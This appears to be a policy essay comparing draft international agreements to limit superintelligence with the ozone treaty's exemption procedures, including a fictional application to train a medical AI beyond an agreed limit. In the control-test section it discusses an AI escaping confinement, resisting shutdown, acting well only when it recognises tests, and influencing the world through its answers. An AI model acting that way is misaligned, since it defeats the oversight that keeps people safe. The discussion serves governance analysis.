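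The evidence for lifting the ban would also be weaker than the conditions suggest. Scher and colleagues argue that researchers can test alignment methods repeatedly only on systems too weak to take over the world, and would have one chance to find out whether the methods also work on a system that could. If they are right, a long record of success would come from weaker systems, and the consensus would depend on extrapolating from them.

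A country that disagreed with the Council and wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other countries could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. These rules follow from the drafters' belief that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. They also mean that a government with good evidence that superintelligence was safe to build would have no lawful way to build it alone.

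The treaty might end for reasons unrelated to safety. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues describe the draft as one way to carry out the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence. They also acknowledge that leaders might suspect a secret project and consider cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Experts could estimate the likelihood that such a project existed, but a finding that superintelligence was still unsafe might not stop a government that expected to lose the race.

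### Finke's criteria

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, starts with the least detailed part of the draft treaty, the conditions for loosening the limits. He calls these relaxation conditions, and imagines governments raising the permitted amount of computation in steps. In his scenario, China and the members of NATO have signed, but some other states have not. The signatories cannot switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

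Finke judges relaxation conditions by four criteria, in this order of importance:

1. **Accuracy:** the condition reflects the real level of risk, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to stop anyone from satisfying it.
2. **Preservation of sovereignty:** a state that changes its mind about AI still has a plausible way out.
3. **Verifiability:** everyone can tell when the world has met the condition.
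4. **Precedent:** earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

He then grades seven approaches:

| Approach | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
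| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers safety research as well as society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks and unemployment. Expert consensus comes under this heading.

Some of the grades are debatable. Finke gives the absence of incidents a medium grade for accuracy, although he explains that a period without incidents under the limits is weak evidence of what would happen without them, and that someone could cause incidents on purpose to keep the limits in place. He rates the precedent for having no condition as low in his text but not in his table. The medium grade for verifying preparedness also seems generous, because he calls how to determine preparedness an open problem.

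The grades show that the conditions easiest to verify, such as a calendar date, tend to be poor indicators of risk. Nobody has yet written a satisfactory test for the most accurate approach.

### His doubts about an expert council

Finke considers a council of AI safety experts whose approval governments would need to relax the limits. One version of the council would estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, for example over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. The agreement would presumably end once it no longer made a catastrophe much less likely, though Finke's wording mistakenly reverses this condition.

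He expects governments to disagree with such a council for two reasons. They might weigh dangers such as mass unemployment and AI that escapes human control differently than the experts do, and they might be more or less cautious. A government that foresaw such disagreements would see the council as a threat to its sovereignty and be less willing to join the agreement.

The objection is strong against a council that decides, but weaker against one that only advises, as the ozone panels do, because governments can decide for themselves how to weigh the considerations and how cautious to be. The drawback is that they can also ignore good advice.

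A council could answer narrower questions instead, and Finke describes several kinds of evidence that it might ask for:

- Developers could prove mathematically that a system meets safety requirements. Tegmark proposed this with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2023. Many people who build AI treat it as impossible in practice.
- Researchers could identify all the concepts that a system uses internally and explain its behaviour in terms of them. They have not agreed on what would count as success.
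- Paid testers could try for a fixed time to make a system produce harmful answers. In one such test, they spent 3,000 hours in total without finding a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people found one within five days.

The last case shows that a system can pass a test and then fail it soon afterwards, when more skilled people try to break it. Ozone reviewers who measure how much gas leaves a furnace don't have this problem. Finke doesn't recommend making any of these tests a condition, and warns that none would be sufficient alone.

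### Five years to write the conditions

Finke proposes imposing the limits first and agreeing later on the conditions for relaxing them. During the first five years, the signatories would set up an organisation to propose these conditions, which would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. Governments would have to accept the conditions, which is meant to prevent them from being too lax or too strict. The same organisation would then determine whether the conditions had been met, so experts might have the final say on that question.

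Finke takes this two-stage design from the 1985 Vienna Convention, in which governments agreed to study the ozone layer before committing to any limits. The Montreal Protocol set those limits two years later. Because AI develops much faster than ozone depletion, he puts the limits in the first stage and leaves the conditions for relaxing them to the second.

A serious weakness of this design is that a government could end the limits by refusing to agree. If governments cannot agree on conditions within five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end, and the extension also requires agreement. Deadlock keeps the ban in place under the draft treaty, but here it would remove the limits even if no scientist thought superintelligence was safe. The Vienna Convention carried a similar risk, because without a later protocol there would have been no binding limits on CFCs.

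AI would also keep advancing during five years of a fixed training limit, as Finke acknowledges, because methods and data would keep improving. If ability per operation kept tripling each year, a training run at the limit after five years would achieve what had needed about 240 times as much computation at the start. Scher and colleagues propose restrictions on research to try to prevent this, but Finke does not assume them.

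Finke would let a state withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, compared with twelve in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Finke wants members to be able to respond if a country outside the agreement starts building a data centre large enough to catch up, and the fastest such construction so far took about four months. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. Scher and colleagues use the longer notice period to make sure that the departing country cannot build superintelligence after it leaves.

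Finke draws on the ozone treaties only for their two-stage design and their withdrawal clause. The clause lets a state leave after four years with a year's notice, and none has done so. He found no criteria for ending the whole treaty in any of the treaties he surveyed, including several on nuclear weapons. That is correct for the Montreal Protocol. The part of the protocol most relevant to his subject, though, is how the parties relax its controls. They have long had conditions for permitting particular uses of a banned chemical, and in 2018 they used an adjustment to loosen the HCFC limit. Finke does not discuss the exemptions, the adjustments or the expert panels.

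### Altman and Brockman's rising limits

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman, its president, set out two principles in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. The first is that there should be limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want the leading laboratories to agree on the limits together.

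This plan would allow superintelligence to be built under limits rather than ban it, but it includes conditions for relaxing those limits. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman said the limits could rise as people gained confidence in safety measures and as human capabilities grew. The second condition, growth in human capabilities, is unrelated to the quality of a laboratory's safeguards. It follows from Altman and Brockman's view that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them on that point and reports that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender control over humanity's future.

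They hold that a scientific consensus on alignment would not be enough to justify building a system of unlimited intelligence. Their standard is therefore stricter in one respect than the conditions Scher and colleagues suggest, which depend mainly on consensus about alignment methods.

The two principles don't specify who would examine a laboratory's safeguards or who could order it to stop. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, calls the principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh if someone outside the laboratories gets the power to refuse them permission. If the laboratories only judged one another, they would all have reason to be lenient.

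### The dispute over perplexity

A limit on intelligence needs a measure of intelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which shows how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity is the average, over all the tokens in a test, of

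−ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A lower figure means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the figures that OpenAI disclosed. GPT-3.5, on which the company based the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematical model, and would reach about 50% in the range OpenAI expects to matter next. Seemingly small improvements in prediction have come with very large changes in what the models can do.

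Perplexity captures improvements in training methods, which the draft treaty's count of operations misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from METR, a group that tests AI systems, who made this point but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for setting the pace. Mowshowitz thinks it is a good candidate for one measure among several.

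Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026. In it, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company, argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that laboratories could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. He did not reject cooperation, and he published Anthropic's own figures.

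OpenAI's disclosures support his first objection. The company says step-by-step reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, although it can help the model solve hard problems. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in ability. His third objection follows from this, because a laboratory at the limit would look for improvements that perplexity does not measure.

The objection about gaming also seems sound. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Its rivals do not have that code, so a common standard would need a test that every laboratory could use. Under a limit, laboratories would want to score badly on that test, which is easier than scoring well. A laboratory might leave material like the test out of its first round of training and teach the model the skills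 it tests later.

Even a measure that nobody could game would not show that a system was safe. At most, regulators could use perplexity to tell when a laboratory had reached a threshold and had to demonstrate its safeguards, and somebody would still have to judge that demonstration.

### Waiting periods and a permanent ban

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the same day Altman and Brockman published theirs. He called for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

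This plan would let a laboratory train a system unless the government stopped it, whereas a conditional ban would forbid training until somebody gave permission. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, because uncertain officials would tend to leave things as they are. Evaluators inside the company would at least see evidence that outsiders cannot, and neither the ozone panels nor the UN's AI panel can count on that access.

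The waiting period is a fixed time limit of the kind Finke rates high for verifiability and low for accuracy. Anyone can count 90 days, but the end of the period shows only that testers have had time to look for problems. Landymore reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. In both cases the company assesses its own work and decides when to proceed.

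Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* has no waiting period and no procedure for permitting superintelligence. If the bill became law, a later Congress and president could still repeal it like any other statute, even without a scientific consensus. This supposedly permanent ban might therefore be easier to lift than the draft treaty's, which could be lifted only if both the United States and China agreed.

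## Applying the ozone model to a request to build superintelligence

None of the draft AI agreements explains how a government would request permission to build a system above the agreed limit and what it would have to prove. The ozone treaty has a procedure for such requests, and applying it to a hypothetical AI request is one way to test whether it suits AI.

### A fictional application

In this fictional case, governments have agreed to limit AI training to the amount of computation used to train the strongest systems of the day. One participating country, Country A, wants its national health laboratory to exceed the limit once to look for Alzheimer's treatments.

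Under the essential-use decision of 1992, which the UNEP Ozone Secretariat reproduces, the experts must advise on the quantity and quality of the chemical, how long the need will last, what controls are feasible and whether existing supplies would do. Country A's application covers the same points:

- **Quantity:** one training run with 100 times the computation that the limit allows.
- **Use:** research on Alzheimer's disease.
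- **Duration:** two years, after which the laboratory will delete the system.
- **Controls:** a single guarded data centre with no connection to the internet.
- **Existing supplies:** the laboratory has tried the strongest legal systems, and they have not found a treatment.

Country A expects the system to outperform every human biologist, but can't rule out that it would also outperform people at nearly everything else. In that case, the laboratory would have built a superintelligence.

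### The four essential-use conditions

Alzheimer's disease is a matter of health, so Country A would probably meet the condition on necessity. Its case is weaker than the inhaler companies' case, because they could point to patients who would struggle to breathe without CFCs the following year, while Country A can only predict that its system will discover something. But the parties to the Montreal Protocol already accept laboratory research as an essential use without asking what each experiment will find.

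The harder argument would be about alternatives, as it was with inhalers. Narrow AI, such as software that predicts how a drug will bind to a protein, would remain legal under most proposals, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes special allowance for it. Country A would say that narrow tools can test ideas about the disease but can't come up with the right ones. The experts could hardly settle this, because nobody knows what narrow AI might achieve in another ten years.

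With inhalers, the parties eventually dealt with such disputes by splitting the request by drug. That worked because each drug needed its own supply of CFCs. Country A's request can't be split this way. Even if the panel found that narrow AI was good enough for designing molecules and that only planning trials needed something stronger, the laboratory would still have to train the whole system, with all its abilities.

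The wording of this condition also shows that the test has little to do with the safety of the thing requested. A substitute counts as an alternative only if it is acceptable for health and the environment, but the parties set no such requirement for the controlled substance itself.

Containment is the nearest equivalent of emission control. Country A would have to take all economically feasible steps to keep the system and any copies of it inside the data centre. The word "economically" is sensible for a gas, because a slightly leaky factory does slightly more damage, but it would be reckless for a superintelligence, since a laboratory could reject stronger confinement as too expensive. Containment could not be complete in any case, because researchers have to read the system's answers, and a system trying to influence the outside world could do so through those answers.

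Existing AI models take the place of stocks. Halon runs out, but people can copy a model as often as they like, so the panel would only have to consider whether existing models are good enough. This is probably the condition that AI experts could apply best, because they could test those models on the same medical problems. However, an applicant with high enough hopes for a stronger system can always say that existing models fall short.

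On these facts an honest panel might well recommend approval. The four conditions cover need, alternatives, leaks and supplies, and none requires the panel to ask whether people could keep the system under control. The parties to the ozone treaty had no reason to include such a condition, because they knew what CFCs do in the stratosphere and could limit the damage by limiting the quantity of CFCs. A limit on computation does not set a comparable limit on what a system might do.

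### Adding a test of control

A fifth condition could follow the parties' procedure for approving destruction technologies. Governments would set a threshold beforehand, and the applicant would have to supply the measurements. For example, Country A might have to show that its system would try to escape from confinement, or resist an order to shut down, in fewer than 1 in 10,000 opportunities. That would match the 99.99% destruction rate that the parties require of a furnace.

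If testers run *n* independent trials and see no failure, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To get below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which automated testing could manage. But the calculation holds only if the system behaves the same way in the trials as it does later. A system that recognised tests and behaved well in them would pass all 30,000. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may also be far too high, because a system with 10,000 opportunities to misbehave every day could meet that threshold and still fail almost once a day on average.

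Country A also faces the problem Ball raised about bans, because it has no system to test until it gets permission to train one.

The best way to deal with this is to grant permission in stages. Country A could first train a system with about three times the permitted computation, test it in confinement, and ask for the next increase only if it passed. Four increases of slightly more than threefold make a hundredfold increase. At each step the experts would extrapolate from a system only somewhat weaker than the one requested, and governments could stop whenever the results looked bad. Governments could also require separate permissions to train a system and to use it, so that nobody relied on its medical advice before the tests were over.

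Building in stages would catch any failure that appears early, which makes it much better than a single leap, but it would miss a failure that appears only when a system becomes strong enough to get away with it. Scher and colleagues expect this problem, and if they are right, the first three steps would produce reassuring results that were very little evidence of safety. The panel also could not tell beforehand which step was the dangerous one.

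### What the procedure would add

Even with an imperfect test of control, the ozone procedure would put the burden of proof on Country A, as it did on Canada with its steam plasma arc. This rule may be the most useful part of the procedure for an AI agreement to copy. So much about superintelligence is uncertain that the evidence would be unclear for many requests, and the rule would keep the limit in place in those cases.

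The permission would also cover only one training run by Country A, for one purpose, and every other country would remain bound by the limit. An expiry date would work less well than it did for chemicals. Patients used up the CFCs in their inhalers, so little was left when an exemption ended. A trained system would still exist after two years, and anyone with a copy could keep running it. Inspectors could watch the laboratory delete the copies they knew about, but they could not do the same for a stolen copy.

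The experts would have to decide whether Country A had met the stated conditions, which is a much narrower question than whether superintelligence is safe. People who disagree deeply about the dangers of AI might still agree that a laboratory had left out half of its test results. Because governments would make the decision, they could not blame the panel if the project went wrong. Critics of the methyl bromide exemptions, for example, could at least name the country that had asked for the most and the meeting where governments had agreed to it.

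### The precedent that Finke could not find

Finke counts expert consensus as progress in preparedness and gives it a low grade for precedent. The ozone record is a reason to raise that grade. For more than thirty years, governments have granted and refused exemptions from a ban after hearing from experts, and they ended the two largest sets of exemptions when companies and farmers no longer needed them.

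But in those cases, technical progress ended exemptions. When companies developed a better inhaler, they lost their claim to CFCs. Finke has the opposite effect in mind, since progress in safety research would have to create an exception to a conditional ban on superintelligence. In the ozone regime, only the approval of destruction technologies works that way, because a country that shows that a process performs well enough gets credit it could not claim before. The ozone record therefore seems to deserve a "medium", the grade Finke gives his own two-stage design.

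The Chemical Weapons Convention, which he does not survey, might give him further support. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), it makes exceptions for limited uses such as medicine and research, and gives its inspectors access to any member state. Its subject is closer to AI than the Montreal Protocol's in one respect, since the exempted material can kill people directly. But its exceptions are part of the treaty and do not depend on a yearly vote on each applicant's evidence.

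### Whether a vote would count as public buy-in

The Statement on Superintelligence also calls for strong public buy-in before the ban is lifted. When the Meeting of the Parties makes a decision, nearly every government in the world consents to it, or at least doesn't object strongly enough to stop it. This offers more than any opinion poll can, because it commits the people who would have to carry out the decision.

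It is still weak evidence of what the public wants. India and Nauru have one vote each, many delegates represent unelected governments, and few people anywhere have heard of a critical-use exemption. The national stage of the ozone process came closer to consulting the public. For instance, thousands of people commented on the American rules for CFC inhalers.

An AI agreement could build on this by requiring each government to win a parliamentary vote or a referendum before its delegate supported a request like Country A's. The delegate's vote would then be reasonable evidence of public consent in a democracy, but in a dictatorship it would show only what the government wanted, whatever voting rule the international meeting used.

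### Small harms and irreversible ones

Governments can tolerate exemptions for ozone-depleting chemicals because each one does a small amount of harm of a known kind, but they have sometimes misjudged the amount. The treaty places no limit on feedstocks, which are chemicals that factories turn into other products. According to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), this was because people assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that production would decline. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* gives the researchers' new projection as 3.6% for the rest of the century. Without further measures, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years.

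An error by a factor of seven is serious, but governments can still correct it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes between catastrophes that humanity could recover from and existential ones, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. After an existential catastrophe, nobody could learn from the mistake and introduce better safeguards. This is a severe problem for the ozone model, because the parties improved their procedures largely by learning from mistakes. They tightened the rules on inhalers when the exemptions stopped shrinking, and the rules on methyl bromide after a disastrous first round.

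A defender of the model could reply that irreversible harm calls for stricter conditions, not a different kind of institution. Governments could approve only steps small enough that they could reverse a failure. This rule seems right for the early stages of Country A's project, when a bad test result would probably cost the laboratory no more than its investment. It doesn't help with the last stage, where it would amount to a permanent refusal if nobody could show that a failure would be reversible.

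If governments refused, people would go on dying of a disease that the system might have cured. Governments would have to weigh those deaths against some chance that the system kills everyone. They could reconsider a refusal the following year but might not be able to reconsider an approval, which is a strong argument for refusing when the evidence is poor.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

A system of permits also depends on people applying for them. The treaty required all countries to stop producing CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, by 2010, and countries reported almost no production. But Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that its concentration in the air fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then only about half as fast. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000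 tonnes, give or take 5,000, although changes in atmospheric circulation might explain up to half of that.

The researchers suspected new production for several reasons. Most emissions come from the northern hemisphere, and the difference in concentration between north and south had grown by 50%. In autumn air samples from an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases from eastern Asia, which they had not done before 2013. Old foam was an unlikely source because the share of its gas that escapes each year would have had to double in fifteen years.

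A year later, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, using stations in South Korea and Japan. It found no significant increase elsewhere, but many regions had no station close enough to detect one.

NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives emissions before, during and after the rise, in thousands of tonnes a year:

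| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Years of higher emissions, from 2014 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The parties reacted swiftly, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, adopting decisions that reminded countries of their duty to report and of the need to combat illegal activity. China had begun inspections in late 2018, before anyone had traced the emissions to particular provinces. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) report in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* that global CFC-11 emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. They think enforcement in China and elsewhere was probably the reason, since the fall came before the pandemic slowed the economy.

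Some doubt remains about what caused the rise in CFC-11 emissions and how much the response to it helped. Chinese inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production compared with the emissions, and nobody has identified the source of the rest of the increase. In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) say only that timely reporting and action in China "perhaps" averted a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. In *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025) note that scientists still dispute how much of the gas came from old products and how much from new production.

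If most of the gas was newly produced, the violation was much larger than anything the parties authorised. Montzka and colleagues calculate that unreported production averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018, or at least 150,000 tonnes over six years, compared with about 101,000 tonnes of CFCs under all the essential-use exemptions over twenty years. Careful review of the inhaler companies' requests did nothing to prevent it. Much of the gas is probably still in foam and will leak out over decades, although the researchers expect it to add less than 2.5% to the chlorine in the atmosphere.

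*Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, a commentary on the treaty, calls the quick detection of the problem an important scientific success. More than five years passed between the start of the rise and the publication of the finding. The description is still fair for a gas that does its damage slowly, but a secret superintelligence project could be finished in much less time.

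It would also leave no trace in the air. Scher and colleagues propose looking for the equipment and the people instead. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and probably no more than tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most powerful systems. Inspectors and intelligence agencies could therefore hope to find a project before it was complete, whereas atmospheric scientists can detect a gas only after somebody has released it. This approach is good as long as dangerous systems need that much hardware. Wasil and colleagues point to the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning. It has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed the work.

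The ozone treaty's monitoring has large gaps. Scientists estimated from air measurements that global HFC-23 emissions were 14,200 tonnes in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025) puts the gap between such estimates and reported emissions at 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes, so countries reported at most about a fifth of the total. In September 2026, the World Meteorological Organization warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Two months later in Kigali, the parties discussed new monitoring stations but could not agree on how to run them, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

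### A common unit of harm

CFC-11 has another role in the treaty, as the standard for the official figures on how much ozone each gas destroys. A gas's figure, called its ozone-depletion potential, is the amount of ozone that a tonne of it destroys, divided by the amount for a tonne of CFC-11. Countries use these figures to add up different gases:

weighted total = (tonnes of gas 1 × potential of gas 1) + (tonnes of gas 2 × potential of gas 2) + …

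Because methyl bromide has an official ozone-depleting potential (ODP) of 0.6, 100 tonnes of it count as 60 ODP tonnes. This unit lets the parties compare requests for different chemicals and set one limit for a whole group of gases.

The treaty's figures for ozone depletion potential are partly a convention. *Observationally-derived Fractional Release Factors, Ozone Depletion Potentials, and Stratospheric Lifetimes* (Tuffnell, Leedham-Elvidge and colleagues, 2026) calculates values of 0.52 for CFC-114 and 0.28 for CFC-115. The treaty lists them at 1.0 and 0.6, about twice as high. The parties can work with outdated figures because they have all agreed to use them.

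AI has no such unit, because neither the number of operations nor perplexity measures the harm a system could do. Governments could adopt a convention for AI too and count operations, which would be good enough for deciding who has to apply. It would be a poor basis for deciding who gets permission, because even an inaccurate ozone-depletion potential has a known relation to the damage. If the figure is twice the true value, the parties overestimate the damage by a factor of two. Nobody can say whether 100 times the computation would make Country A's system slightly more dangerous or enormously so.

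### A review that takes most of a year

If Country A applied by the end of January, as the ozone timetable requires, it would wait until October or November for a decision. If training methods kept improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the same amount of computation would become about 2.3 times as effective over those nine months. The panel would therefore have assessed a weaker system than the one the laboratory could train after the decision. Four stages would take about four years.

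Under a ban, though, the delay mainly harms the applicant. Governments could also tie the permission to the methods described in the application and require a new application if the laboratory changed them. They could have a standing committee that met every month, at some expense. The ozone parties, by contrast, are trying to save money by shortening their meetings. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in 2027 they will try out a preparatory meeting of four days instead of five and have the technology panel present its progress report online.

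Competition is the more serious threat to a slow review. If a country outside the agreement were catching up, governments might abandon a four-year procedure even if it was working well.

### Applicants who are also judges

The United States was the largest applicant for methyl bromide exemptions and also helped rule on the requests. But it was only one of nearly 200 parties, and its exemptions eventually fell to zero. Very few countries could train a system like Country A's, and the most capable are rivals. If Country A were the United States, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave China as the only other country with a veto.

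Rivalry could make the judges strict, since China and the United States would each have good reason to look for flaws in the other's application. But they might also agree to approve each other's projects, and the countries without a veto could not stop them.

Wasil and colleagues describe how other treaties have dealt with powerful members. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a board of 35 countries. Thirteen have seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the wider membership elects the other 22, so the leading nuclear countries do not have a majority. The United States and Russia oversaw the New START nuclear weapons treaty through a joint commission that decided by consensus. When Russia halted inspections in 2022, there was no third country on the commission to outvote it.

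A board like the nuclear agency's, with a rule that no country may vote on its own request, would be a good design for AI. The United States and China probably would not accept it. They might if each feared the other's project more than it valued its own, which is also when they would be most likely to agree to a ban in the first place.

### The ozone treaty and the IPCC on the same points

The table scores how useful each model would be to governments deciding on Country A's request. A model gets two points if governments could use it with few changes, one if it would be partly useful, and none if it would not be useful. The scores are rough judgements.

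| | Ozone treaty | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | 2: the applicant supplies the evidence | 0: it has no applicants |
| Narrow, temporary permission | 2: most exemptions cover a stated use and expire | 0: it grants no permission |
| Defined question for experts | 2: whether an applicant meets set conditions | 1: occasionally, as with 1.5 degrees of warming |
| Governments answer for the decision | 2: they grant or refuse the request | 0: they approve a summary |
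| Assessment of the danger | 1: in general reports, but not in exemption reviews | 1: in general, but not for one project |
| Irreversible harm | 0: it relies on correcting mistakes | 1: it assesses irreversible changes, such as the loss of ice sheets |
| Detection of people who never apply | 1: air monitoring found the CFC-11, but late | 0: it does not check compliance |
| Common unit that would work for AI | 0: ozone-depletion potential does not | 0: carbon dioxide equivalents do not |
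| Speed | 1: most of a year | 0: three years for the report on 1.5 degrees |
| Protection against powerful applicants | 1: many parties vote, but so does the applicant | 1: many governments take part, but a few can hold up a summary |
| Public buy-in | 1: governments consent to the decision | 0: there is no decision to consent to |
| **Total out of 22** | **13** | **4** |

Eight of the ozone treaty's 13 points come from the first four rows, which concern how governments handle a request. Each model scores two points in total on the next four rows, which concern the danger and how to detect and measure it. Someone who thinks procedure matters little until researchers know how to control a superintelligence could therefore reasonably call the comparison a draw.

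Governments could combine the two. They could accept no applications until a general scientific assessment, like those the IPCC produces, found that methods of controlling AI had reached an agreed standard, and then review individual projects as the ozone parties do. Bengio warned in 2026 that science cannot yet guarantee against catastrophic harm, which suggests that Country A would have to wait.
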